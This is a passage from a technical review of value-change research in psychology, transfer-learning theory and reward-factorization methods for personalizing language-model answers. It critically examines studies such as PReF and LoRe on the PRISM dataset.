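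In the other, 60 students memorized similar words, answered 48 quiz questions and said which answers they wanted to know more about. Students who had memorized self-direction words were curious about 46% of the answers they didn't know, compared with 36% for the control group and 24% for students who had memorized security words.

In both experiments, the security and self-direction groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group by the usual two-sided test. So these experiments are weak evidence that priming one value suppresses behavior associated with its opposite.

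Another experiment, with 116 students, compared priming with tradition words to priming with stimulation words. The students rated how much they had various traits compared with the average student. Those primed with tradition words denied their negative traits less than the control group did, and those primed with stimulation words denied them more. Ratings of positive traits didn't differ between the groups.

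The clearest results came from the last experiment, which had 112 students, five of whom the researchers excluded. Compared with the control group, students who had sorted achievement words found more words in a puzzle (by 0.88 standard deviations) and offered less unpaid time to help the researcher (by 0.60). Students who had sorted benevolence words offered more time (by 0.98) and found fewer words (by 0.37), though the difference in words was not quite significant.

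These effects are very large for a few minutes of sorting words, and similar findings have replicated badly. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to closely replicate 49 priming findings. Of the 18 attempts that included one of the original authors, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams did, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 in the original studies. The replications averaged 434 people, compared with 63 in the original studies.

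*Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018) tested whether reading hostile sentences makes people see others as more hostile. The two effects it measured were each about 0.08 points and went in opposite directions.

The independent replications seem a better guide to whether priming works than Dai and colleagues' *Priming Behavior* (2023), which combined 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37. That average remained stable after several corrections for unpublished results, but Mac Giolla and colleagues argue that no correction fully repairs a biased set of studies. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), about the claim that words related to old age make people walk more slowly, reports that priming theorists have largely abandoned the research after large preregistered studies failed to find the effect.

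The five experiments by Maio and colleagues appear to have no published direct replications. The priming results therefore deserve little weight. The ranking experiment deserves more because students read and wrote openly about values, so its effects don't depend on subtle cues.

### How values change over months and years

Bardi and colleagues measured people's values twice and subtracted the first score from the second. They did this in four groups:

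| People | Number | Time between measurements | Variation in change along two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school students, mostly in Germany | 811 | 9 months | 36% |
| New students at the University of Kent | 129 | 1 year | 36% |
| New students at the University of Kent | 119 | 3 months | 33% |
| Australian adults | 135 | 2 years | 33% |

In each group, a map of the changes looked much like Schwartz's circle. Bardi and colleagues conclude that when one value becomes more important, compatible values show "slight increases" and conflicting values decrease.

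They don't publish the full table of correlations, but the 36% gives an idea of their size. They centered the scores of the three student groups, so suppose the changes in ten values add up to zero, have equal spread and follow an evenly spaced circle. Two dimensions then carry 3.6 of the total variance of 10, and the other 6.4 is spread over the seven remaining directions. The correlation between changes in two values at an angle θ on the circle is

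$$r = 0.177\cos\theta - 0.091$$

Neighboring values would correlate at .05 and opposing values at −.27. Centering alone would put every pair at −.11, so the circle shifts the correlations by about .16 in each direction. Centering helps explain why the increases are so slight while the decreases are larger.

When security rises by one standard deviation of change, the best guess from these figures is that self-direction falls by 0.27 standard deviations, which would be about 0.16 points on a six-point scale among the high school students.

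Real changes may be more closely related than this, because subtracting one noisy score from another leaves mostly noise. If a questionnaire has reliability ρ and people's scores on the two occasions correlate at *r*, the share of the variance in the changes that is real is roughly

$$\frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

This is (.79 − .61)/(1 − .61), or 46%, for achievement, the most consistently measured value in the high school group. It is probably lower for the other values.

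Some changes didn't fit the circle. Over three months at Kent, changes in stimulation and hedonism correlated at −.26, although the two values are neighbors and should change together. Among the Australian adults, changes in security correlated weakly (.17) with changes in the part of universalism that concerns equality and peace. The circle puts security and universalism roughly at right angles, which predicts little or no relation. Chance can produce such exceptions in samples of this size, but it also raises the share of variation that two dimensions appear to capture.

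All four studies also measured values in a way that makes them compete. The Australian adults repeatedly picked the most and least important values from a list, so choosing one meant passing over others. Bardi and colleagues reply that competition doesn't determine which values fall, and the order of the values on their maps supports this. The researchers also tried uncentered scores and call the results promising, but the software ran into errors with the three smaller samples.

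Foad and colleagues cite a later longitudinal study by Vecchione and colleagues (2016) as further evidence that opposing values change in opposite directions. But people don't always see their own values changing this way. In Foad and colleagues' four studies, with 934 participants in total, younger people said that self-transcendence, self-enhancement and openness had all become more important to them, and they expected this to continue. Only some of the older groups expected to care more about others and less about their own success. These perceptions may not match what actually changed.

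Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments, mostly with university students, and concluded that it is possible to change people's values deliberately. Predicting which values will change is harder. *A web-based prosocial intervention can shape adolescents' values* describes a program of four online tasks that encouraged teenagers to help others during the pandemic. Compared with 56 teenagers who didn't take part, the 84 who did came to care more about tradition, conformity and security, but not significantly more about benevolence and universalism. The paper explains this by suggesting that, at the time, following rules and keeping one's distance were easier ways to help people than being close to them. If so, the effect of promoting a value depends partly on how people are able to act on it.

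### Conflict, or something that looks like it

Bardi and colleagues attribute the pattern to recurring conflicts. If security and self-direction both became more important to an employee, every objectionable request from her boss would make her feel torn. She would also be unsure what to think of a colleague who complied. Over time, she could avoid this discomfort by caring less about one of the two values. This explanation fits the finding, described earlier, that the circle appears in acts people choose and not in acts they have to do. It also implies that the pressure to care less about one value should be weak for someone like Nadia, who seldom faces such choices. None of these studies compared people who face many conflicts with people who face few.

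Shared causes could produce the same correlations. Suppose that living somewhere dangerous makes people care more about security and, separately, less about self-direction. With security *S*, self-direction *D* and danger *U* all in standard deviations, and *e* standing for everything else, the two accounts might be:

$$\text{conflict:}\quad D = -0.3\,S + e$$

$$\text{shared cause:}\quad S = 0.6\,U + e_1, \qquad D = -0.5\,U + e_2$$

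Both accounts give a correlation of −.30 between security and self-direction. But if someone persuades people to value security one standard deviation more while their surroundings stay equally dangerous, self-direction falls by 0.3 standard deviations in the first account and stays the same in the second.

Measuring the same people twice doesn't rule out a shared cause, because one event can affect several values at once. Among the Australian adults, those who had experienced more upheaval, such as the death of a spouse, showed more change in their values (a correlation of .25). Bardi and colleagues also describe research in which people valued security more after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and later returned to valuing it as much as before. If self-direction had fallen over the same period, fear could have caused both changes.

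Questionnaires might also create some of the pattern. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values*, warn that people may adjust their answers to seem consistent, using their own theories about which values conflict. People may also give similar ratings to words with similar meanings. These tendencies, along with rating habits and centering, could make values look more opposed than they are.

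To test this, Pakizeh and colleagues timed people as they rated one value straight after another. In one experiment, 44 students rated the second value faster if it was close to the first on the circle or opposite it than if the two were unrelated. The result held in a repeat with 48 students, even after allowing for how similar in meaning the students thought the words were. In a separate experiment, 52 students chose which of two values mattered more to them. They decided fastest when the values were opposites, as one would expect if people usually prefer one side of the circle.

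These results are good evidence that people mentally link opposing values. They don't show that strengthening one value weakens the other, since a person can associate two ideas, such as hot and cold, without one weakening the other. Values farther apart on the circle also received more different ratings, but the correlations were weak (.14 and .07).

Real conflict between values probably contributes to the circle, because a shared cause in people's lives can't easily explain the ranking experiment's results, and the opposing effects appeared in all four of its conditions. But students in that experiment may have changed how they wanted to appear rather than what they valued, and the opposing effects didn't appear in the experiment that used ratings. A better test would raise one value, have people rate all of them without forcing a choice, and repeat the ratings months later.

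### What this means for transfer

An assistant that only guesses at a user's values doesn't need to know what causes the correlation between them. Even if danger explains why people who value security care less about self-direction, knowing how much a user values one still helps the assistant guess how much they value the other, as long as the user comes from a population similar to the one where the correlation was found.

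An assistant needs to know whether a change in one value causes changes in others to predict how a person will change. Suppose a burglary makes Marta care more about security. An assistant that had learned only from differences between people might conclude that she now wants less say over her plans. The longitudinal studies would justify only a small adjustment, and that adjustment is an average that could hide large differences between people. An average effect of −0.3 could mean that everyone changes a little, or that three people in ten change a lot and the rest don't change at all.

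To help with a particular decision, the assistant also needs to know the options. If Nadia asks it to help her find a new job, it should first look for one that offers both security and self-direction, rather than assume she has to give one up.

A developer who wants to change a language model's values has even less evidence to rely on. The human evidence comes from people who live with the consequences of their choices and may adjust their values to avoid repeated conflict. Training changes a model by a different process, which may involve no pressure to avoid such conflict.

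## When learning one value helps with another

A system that has learned about tradition may handle conformity differently as a result. This can happen in three ways:

- prediction: knowing how much Marta values tradition improves a guess about how much she values conformity
- faster learning: a system that can already recognize what tradition-minded people care about needs fewer examples to learn about conformity
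- side effects: training a chatbot to respect tradition changes its behavior when conformity is at stake

Each has its own test.

| Effect | What to compare | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Errors in guessing new people's conformity, with and without knowing their tradition scores | Smaller errors with the tradition scores |
| Faster learning | Two copies of a system, one already trained on tradition, after the same number of conformity examples | Fewer errors from the copy trained on tradition |
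| Side effects | A chatbot's behavior on conformity after training on tradition, and after equal training on something unrelated | A difference between the two |

The unrelated training is needed because almost any training changes a chatbot a little. If training on cooking questions shifts its advice about conformity as much as training on tradition does, the shift has nothing to do with tradition.

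These effects can occur separately. To learn how much people care about equality or loyalty, a system has to recognize who gains and who loses from a plan. Once it has learned to do this from judgments about equality, it should learn about loyalty faster, even if how much a person cares about equality doesn't help predict how much they care about loyalty.

### Predicting a value and copying it

Suppose two values have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r*. A guess based on the correlation has an average squared error of 1 − *r*², compared with 1 for guessing the average. A cruder learner might assume that the second value equals the first, which gives an error of

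$$1 + 1 - 2r = 2(1-r)$$

Copying therefore beats guessing the average only if *r* is above .5. The table applies both methods to correlations from earlier sections.

| Pair of values | Correlation | Error when using the correlation | Error when copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors in the ten-value example | .32 | .90 | 1.36 |
| Opposites in the ten-value example | −.40 | .84 | 2.80 |
| Humility and not upsetting people | .58 | .66 | .84 |
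| Openness and conservation, worldwide average | −.73 | .47 | 3.46 |

A learner that copies does badly with the neighbor and far worse with the opposite, even though the opposite is the better predictor.

Knowing only the sign of the correlation helps somewhat, but the learner has to be cautious. If it reverses Marta's score on one value to predict her score on the opposite one, its error is 2(1 − .4), or 1.2, which is still worse than the error of 1 from guessing the average. If it reverses the score and shrinks it to a fifth, the error is .88. Predicting the neighboring value by shrinking the score to a fifth without reversing it gives an error of .91.

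A system can apply what it learned about one value to others even if nobody designed it to. If it gives each user a single score for "likes this sort of thing", it will apply what it learned about tradition to everything else. Some methods for learning several tasks at once also assume that the tasks are similar and make their estimates more alike. *A Convex Formulation for Learning Task Relationships in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Yeung, 2012) describes a method that estimates the relationships from the data instead. It can represent negative correlations and identify outlier tasks, which are unrelated to the rest.

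Predicting a value from other values helps less once an assistant has asked about that value directly. Suppose Marta answers a question about the second value, and the noise in her answer has the same variance as the value itself. Her answer alone reduces the error from 1 to .50. Combining it with a first value that correlates at −.40 reduces the error to .46. After four such questions, the error is .20 without the first value and .19 with it.

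### When transfer does harm

Copying at a correlation of .32 is an example of negative transfer, because the learner would have done better to ignore the first value. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) gives a formal definition. If a learning algorithm *A* has data *S* from a source task and data *T* from the target task, negative transfer occurs when

$$\text{error}\big(A(S,T)\big) > \text{error}\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big)$$

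where both errors are on the target task and ∅ means no source data. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) calls the difference between the two errors the negative transfer gap. In the copying example, the gap is 1.36 − 1, or .36.

The definition uses the same algorithm on both sides of the comparison. If it compared each algorithm with the best possible one, a poor algorithm that made no real use of the source data would count as negative transfer. Negative transfer therefore depends on the learner as well as on the two values. The same pair can help one learner and harm another, as the table of correlations shows.

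The amount and type of data matter too. A related task with plenty of data doesn't always help one with little, though people often assume it does. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) constructs an example where the source task helps or harms the target task depending on how many examples the source has and how their features vary together. A system might learn about tradition from thousands of holiday plans in which the traditional option is also the cheap one. It could confuse thrift with respect for custom, and more plans of the same type wouldn't correct the mistake.

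Side effects can arise from the training process itself. Most training works by small steps, each of which changes the system's parameters to reduce its error. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients of the errors on two tasks, meaning the directions in which a change of parameters would increase each error fastest. A step of size η that reduces the first error changes the second by about

$$-\eta \, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

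If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, the product is positive and the second error also falls, but if they point in opposing directions, the second error rises. The survey reports that earlier studies linked such conflicts to negative transfer. It gives the example of multilingual models, where performance is especially likely to drop on the languages with the most data. Those languages probably have the least to gain from the others, much as Marta's other values can add little to what we learn from her answers to direct questions.

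*Sharing to learn and learning to share* (2021), a review of methods for sharing knowledge between tasks, points out that even related tasks may have contradictory requirements. A user who loves tradition and one who loves novelty both need a chatbot that can tell a customary wedding toast from an unusual one, but each wants a different kind. A system should therefore share the ability to recognize custom for both users, but learn separately how much each likes custom.

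### Learning the features once

The usual mathematical model of this arrangement gives every task the same features and its own short list of weights. A task can be one user's preferences, or one value that raters judge separately. The score of answer *x* for task *j* is

$$r_j(x) = w_{j1}\phi_1(x) + w_{j2}\phi_2(x) + \dots + w_{jk}\phi_k(x)$$

Abbeel and Ng used this kind of sum, but here the learner has to discover the features. Reward factorization applies this model to chatbot users.

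Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyze a learner that works in two stages. It first fits the features and all the weights together, using *n* examples from each of *T* training tasks. It then keeps the features fixed and uses *m* examples from a new task to estimate only that task's *k* weights. If each example consists of *d* raw measurements and the features are weighted sums of them, the error on the new task is at most about

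$$\frac{dk}{nT} + \frac{k}{m}$$

times the variance of the noise, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first part comes from mistakes in the features, and all the training tasks help to reduce it. The second part comes from mistakes in the new weights. A learner that starts from nothing has an error of about *d*/*m*.

Suppose there are 1,000 raw measurements, 10 features, and 200 training tasks with 5,000 examples each. With 100 examples of a new task, the two parts are .01 and .10, for a total of .11. A learner without the training tasks would need about 9,100 examples of the new task to do as well.

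This result assumes that each training task has many more examples than there are raw measurements, which here means at least several thousand examples. That is realistic if each task is a value that many raters judge, but few users would answer thousands of questions about themselves.

Most of the saving comes from reducing 1,000 measurements to ten features, and none of it requires the ten weights to be correlated. Du and colleagues also analyze learners with no fixed limit on the number of features. These benefit if a few directions account for most of the differences between tasks, which the researchers measure with an "intrinsic rank". If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the average table of products between weights, it equals

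$$\frac{\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1} + \sqrt{\lambda_2} + \dots\right)^2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots}$$

For the ten values in the earlier circle example, with eigenvalues of 2.6, 2.6 and eight of 0.6, this gives 8.9 out of a possible 10, so the circle barely simplifies the problem for this type of learner. Learning to recognize the ten values in text could greatly reduce the data needed, even though the correlations between them reduce it very little.

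### Why the training tasks have to differ

More examples don't always give the learner better features. Earlier theory assumed only that the training tasks and the new task are drawn at random from the same collection. Du and colleagues explain that under this assumption alone, the guaranteed error depends on the number of tasks, and in the worst case even unlimited examples of each task don't reduce it. For example, a million judgments about tradition and a million about conformity may contain no information about a feature that matters only for stimulation.

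Transfer requires training tasks that together depend on all the features a new task might use, a condition Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) call task diversity in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*. The learner observes only scores or choices, which depend on the features through each task's weights. If every training task gives a feature zero weight, the learner can replace that feature with anything and still fit the data perfectly, so transfer fails when a new task depends on it.

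When scores are weighted sums of features, diversity means that the weights of the training tasks, taken as directions in a *k*-dimensional space, together span the whole space. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a bound for logistic regression, which is closely related to how reward models learn, because the Bradley-Terry formula is logistic regression on the difference between two answers. Leaving out constants and logarithms again, the error on a new task is at most

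$$\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{\frac{dk^2}{nT}} + \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

The number ν measures how well the training tasks cover the direction they cover least. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of pairwise products of a task's weights, averaged over the training tasks. If ν is zero, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing.

A strong correlation between values makes one easier to predict from the other, but it also loosens the bound on the error from imperfect features. Suppose people's weights on tradition and conformity each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and they correlate at ρ. The eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, so ν, the smaller one, is 1 − ρ when ρ is positive. At a correlation of .5, the bound is twice what it would be for uncorrelated weights. At .95, it is 20 times as large. A typical person's conformity is then easy to guess from her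 attachment to tradition, but the training data contain few people who care about one and not the other, and so little evidence of how the two differ. The learner would serve such people poorly, although the actual error may be well below the bound.

Diverse weights don't help if the examples are too similar. Du and colleagues also require the raw measurements in the training examples to vary in every direction that they vary in the new task. An assistant that learned from holiday plans may not have learned to recognize respect for custom at a funeral, even if the travelers were diverse.

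Experiments suggest that task diversity is a matter of degree. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) studies models that learn a new task from examples in their prompt. It finds that transfer can work after training on a fairly small number of tasks, and works better when the new task is close to the training tasks. It also notes that a model trained on a few tasks may master them completely and still improve little on others.

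### When a system can learn what each user wants

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) applies these ideas to a chatbot that serves a fixed group of users. Each user has a list of weights on shared features, and the system knows neither the weights nor the features. In every round, a user asks something, the system offers two or more answers, and the user picks one. The system then finds the features and weights that best fit all the choices so far.

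Kang measures success by regret. In each round, this is the difference between how much the user would like the best available answer and how much she would like the one the system ranks highest:

$$\text{regret} = r_i(x, \text{best answer}) - r_i(x, \text{system's top answer})$$

Regret is bounded if its total stays below some fixed number, however long the system runs. For example, if the chance of a wrong top answer halves every 1,000 rounds, the system will make about 1,400 mistakes in all. If the chance falls as 1 divided by the number of rounds, the total grows forever, but only logarithmically, reaching about 14 mistakes after a million rounds and 28 after a trillion. Bounded regret is the better guarantee, but the bounded total could be larger than the logarithmic one for a very long time.

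The theorem relies on two main assumptions. First, the true features and weights are among the candidates the system considers, and these candidates form a closed, limited set in which small changes to the parameters make small changes to the scores. Second, each user's favorite answer scores higher than every alternative by at least a fixed margin, so a system can get the scores slightly wrong and still rank the right answer first.

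Kang's user-diversity condition concerns mistakes about the features. Suppose a candidate has nearly the right weights for every user but the wrong features, and this leads it to recommend worse answers. Let *g* be the list of errors in its features for a particular answer, and *w* a user's list of true weights. The condition requires the average of

$$(w \cdot g)^2$$

over users, questions and answers to stay above some positive number for all such candidates. In other words, any mistake that would lead to bad recommendations must also change how much some users should like the answers, so that their choices can expose it. It is enough for the users' weights to span every direction, because then no error in the features is invisible to everyone.

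When the condition holds, wrong candidates fit the users' choices measurably worse than the true one. The chance that a wrong candidate still looks best after *t* rounds shrinks exponentially, so total regret is bounded. The system's ordinary answers provide enough information, so it doesn't need to experiment deliberately. When the condition fails, some pair of candidates recommends different answers but predicts almost identical choices. A learner needs a long time to tell which one is true, and Kang proves that for a broad class of learners the worst-case regret grows at least logarithmically. Kang therefore calls the condition necessary and sufficient.

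But under the paper's assumptions, the user-diversity condition always holds, so the result about failure applies to no population that meets those assumptions. Kang proves in the appendix that any candidate that gives these users worse answers also fits their choices worse by at least a fixed amount, and separately that this property is equivalent to the user-diversity condition. It holds because Kang counts regret only for the users who supply the data. If none of them cares about novelty, failing to recognize novelty will never make a system's answers worse for them.

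Kang's simulations don't test a lack of diversity among users either. In the main one, ten simulated users had weights on ten features, and together those weights spanned all ten directions. Kang ran it once at each of three settings, for 400,000 rounds each time. Regret almost stopped growing in every run, with the total rising by less than 1% in the second half. But even in the run that settled soonest, the last mistake came after about 103,000 rounds. That is roughly 10,000 choices per user, far more than a real assistant would have to learn from.

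### New users with unfamiliar values

Diversity becomes a real constraint when someone new arrives, which is the case that Tripuraneni and colleagues analyze. Suppose answers differ in three features: how customary they are, how well they follow rules, and how novel they are. The features are uncorrelated and have equal spread. A developer trains a system on many users until it has learned everything their choices can reveal, and then keeps the features fixed. A new user gives equal positive weight to custom and novelty and doesn't care about rules. How well the system can serve her depends on the people it learned from:

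| Training users' weight on novelty | What their choices reveal | Share of the variation in the new user's scores that the system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everyone | Custom and rules | 50% |
| The same positive weight for everyone | All three features | 100% |
| Always the exact opposite of their weight on custom | Rules, and custom minus novelty | 0% |

In the top row, nobody in the training population is interested in novelty. The system can therefore learn at most the half of the new user's preferences that concerns custom, no matter how many questions she answers.

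The middle row shows that a system can learn a value even when it doesn't vary between people. Everyone in that row likes novelty equally, so a factor analysis of differences between people would miss it. But their liking for novelty still affects which answers they choose, and the system can separate it from custom and rules because people's weights on those two vary independently.

The bottom row is the biggest problem for the argument from low dimension. These users' preferences have only two dimensions, and how much a user likes custom exactly predicts how they feel about novelty. The system serves all of them perfectly, but it has learned a single feature, "customary and not novel", which gives it no information about a person who likes both equally.

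Real values are never so completely opposed. If people's weights on features correlated as openness and conservation do, at −.73 on average and −.86 in the most extreme sample, ν would be .27 and .14 respectively. The bound on the error from imperfect features would then be about four and seven times as large as for uncorrelated weights. People who prize both values would be uncommon in the training data, but the system could learn to serve them with enough data.

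Even if values have few dimensions, transfer therefore works only if the training data covers those dimensions and the new value lies within them. If a value depends on something outside the learned features, knowing more about the other values won't help. *Features are fate* (2024), a theoretical study of transfer, argues similarly that a pretrained model's features determine which new tasks it can transfer to. A developer can let the features change when a new user arrives, but the system then has to learn the missing feature from that user's own answers. It would usually be cheaper to recruit training users with unusual combinations of values, and to test the system on people whose combinations it has never seen.

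## Whether a few dimensions capture people's preferences between AI answers

A developer who wants to serve many users with the same learned features needs to know how many features the users' choices depend on. In reward factorization, those features are base reward functions, and each user has their own weights on them. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) developed a version called PReF in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*.

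### Splitting a table of choices

Suppose three people compare four pairs of answers. The columns show how answer A differs from answer B, and the numbers show how much higher each person would score A.

| | A is more formal | A is longer | A is more formal and longer | A is more formal but shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Jonas | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Elif | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

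The third column is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second. Two weights per person, one for formality and one for length, therefore reproduce the whole table. PReF turns such scores into choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{user } i \text{ picks A}) = \sigma\big(\lambda_{i1}\phi_1 + \lambda_{i2}\phi_2 + \dots + \lambda_{iJ}\phi_J\big)$$

Each λ is one of the user's weights, each φ is the difference between A and B on one base function, and *J* is the number of base functions. Marta's 1.5 in the first column gives her an 82% chance of picking A.

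A real dataset contains only the choices, recorded as 1 for A and 0 for B, and most of the table is empty because nobody judges every pair. PReF estimates the weights and base functions from these choices in three steps.

First, it applies singular value decomposition, which approximates the table of choices *C* as a sum of simpler tables:

$$C \approx s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots + s_J u_J v_J^\top$$

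Each *u* has one number per user, each *v* has one number per pair of answers, and multiplying a *u* by a *v* gives a full table. The sizes *s* run from largest to smallest, so the first few terms capture as much of the table as possible. These terms provide rough starting values for the users' weights and the pairs' scores.

Second, PReF trains a neural network to predict those scores from the text of the prompts and answers, so it can score answers that nobody has judged. Third, it adjusts the network and the users' weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible (maximum likelihood estimation), with a penalty on large user weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out the decomposition or the penalty, the results varied much more between training runs.

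The individual base functions have no fixed meaning. In the example, replacing "formal" and "long" with "formal and long" and "formal and short" would give exactly the same predictions once each person's weights were adjusted. PReF also doesn't subtract the average choice before the decomposition, so one base function may mostly reflect what nearly everyone likes.

### Choosing questions for a new user

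When someone new arrives, PReF keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only her *J* weights. It picks each question to reduce its uncertainty about them as much as possible. If φ now stands for the whole list of differences between two answers, the uncertainty about a pair is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi}, \qquad H = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\phi_s\phi_s^\top + \beta I$$

The sum runs over the questions Marta has already answered, *p* is the predicted chance that she picks A, and β is the size of the penalty. *H* is large in directions that earlier questions have explored, so its inverse is large where the system still knows little. If she has answered three questions about length, the next pair should be two answers of equal length that differ in formality. With this method, 15 questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

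Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF needed about 25 times less data from a user than a model trained on that user alone, which required more than 500 comparisons. With fewer than ten answers from a user, PReF was also 10% to 15% better than one model shared across users at telling preferred AI answers from rejected ones.

They also varied the number of base functions on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and people in many countries. Going beyond six brought diminishing returns. But they used only 40 answers per user, and each extra base function adds a weight to estimate from those answers. Six may therefore be the best number to use with 40 answers, rather than the number of dimensions that preferences have. The singular values also leveled off at about six, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the 40-answer limit. However, about 97% of that table was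 empty, and noise in such a sparse table can hide weak dimensions.

### Dimensions that the researchers built in

The main weakness of these results is that language models made nearly all the choices. For the Attributes dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven attributes: length, formality, humor, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. Each simulated user had a preference for more or less of two of them, such as shorter and more formal answers. The 21 possible pairs, each with four combinations of more and less, give 84 users. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote contrasting answers with these traits and chose between them on behalf of each user.

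PReF recovered axes that the researchers had built in, such as informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate. This shows only that PReF can find a few dimensions when they exist.

The dataset also shows that reward factorization can reduce the data needed without any transfer between preferences. Every combination of traits appears equally often, so knowing a simulated user's taste in length doesn't help PReF predict whether she wants formality.

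PRISM's real participants rarely judged the same pair of answers, and PReF needs that overlap to build its table. So Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4o participants' profiles, including their age, religion, country and own description of their values, and asked it to choose as each person would. They used 2,262 controversial prompts and sampled 50 simulated participants for each pair of answers. To make the answers differ, another language model revised one answer in each pair to suit a randomly chosen participant.

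The six base functions therefore describe how GPT-4o simulates people from short profiles. A single model simulated everyone, and it may have made people with similar profiles more alike than they are. It also had no information about preferences that a profile doesn't mention. Both problems would make human preferences look simpler than they are. A language model also judged the comparisons on PRISM in which answers personalized after ten choices beat ordinary answers 80.2% of the time, so the same problems affect that result.

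Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that most available datasets don't include several people's choices between the same two answers, which leaves the learning problem without a well-defined solution. For example, if Marta judges only wedding toasts and Jonas only political essays, a difference between their choices could come from the people or from the topics. They call a large dataset with overlapping judgments an important goal for future work.

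They did test PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. (The appendix shows results for 25.) PReF estimated each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalized revision of it. Volunteers chose the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

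That result is encouraging because the base functions came entirely from simulated users. But the volunteers never compared their personalized answers with answers personalized for someone else. If nearly all of them liked concise answers, a concise revision given to everyone might have won just as often. Some volunteers preferred the personalized answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven attributes may not have included anything the indifferent group cared about.

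### Predicting real people's choices

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used the choices that PRISM's participants actually made. The full PRISM dataset covers 1,500 people from 75 countries and 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, starts from an existing reward model that turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. Each base function is a weighted sum of those numbers. A choice between two toasts and a choice between two essays can therefore help fit the same base function, so people don't have to judge the same pairs.

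LoRe requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. Someone who dislikes long answers can't have a negative weight on length, so the system needs a separate base function for brevity. Because the weights must add up to 1, a higher weight on one function leaves less for the others. The weights therefore tend to correlate negatively even if the preferences don't conflict, much as value ratings do after centering.

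Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 base functions and kept the number that best predicted held-out choices, so the number is a setting tuned to the data and the method. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) appears to use 12 on PRISM, twice as many as PReF.

The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data. PAL places each user at a point in a shared space and scores answers by their distance from that point. VPL uses a neural network to compress a user's past choices into a short code.

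| Dataset | New users | Choices known per new user | One shared model | PAL | VPL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 training choices per person | 20 | 50 | 60.0% | 64.9% | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 training choices per person | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| Simulated users with very diverse preferences | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |

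The PRISM result is the strongest of these in favor of reward factorization, because the people were real, numerous and new to the system. Still, a gain of ten points from about four choices per person is surprisingly large. LoRe's accuracy rose with more choices from each new user, so some of the gain comes from personalization. Giving each person another person's weights would be a simple way to measure how much. If accuracy stayed near 71%, better base functions would explain most of the improvement.

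On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the training data grew by half, mainly because the shared model improved. PAL's results on PRISM also show why it matters to test on new people. PAL predicted 70.8% of the choices of people it had trained on, almost the same as LoRe, but did worse than the shared model on people it hadn't trained on.

The simulated users in the last row come from PersonalLLM, a benchmark that builds each user as a weighted mixture of ten reward models, so their preferences can't have more than ten dimensions. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, used the same benchmark for a method that predicts preferences from facts about the user, such as age and education. With 20 such facts and 4,096 numbers per answer, a model of every interaction between them needs 81,920 parameters.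 If the interactions have only five dimensions, 20,580 are enough. Fitting fewer parameters would take much less data, but Lee and colleagues assume the low dimension and don't test whether it holds for real people.

### Dimensions of answers and of explanations

Two other projects count something different. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the directions in which preferred answers differ from rejected ones, and called the result Decomposed Reward Models. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) grouped the likely reasons for people's choices into categories.

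| Method | What counts as a dimension | How many | Test on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | A base function learned from many users' choices | 6 on PRISM | 67% win rate with 28 volunteers |
| LoRe | A base function built on an existing model's embeddings | 2 to 50, picked by validation | 71% accuracy on PRISM |
| Decomposed Reward Models | A direction in which two answers differ | 2,048 or 4,096, with little gain beyond 100 | None |
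| Canonical basis | A category of reasons for preferring an answer | 21 | None |

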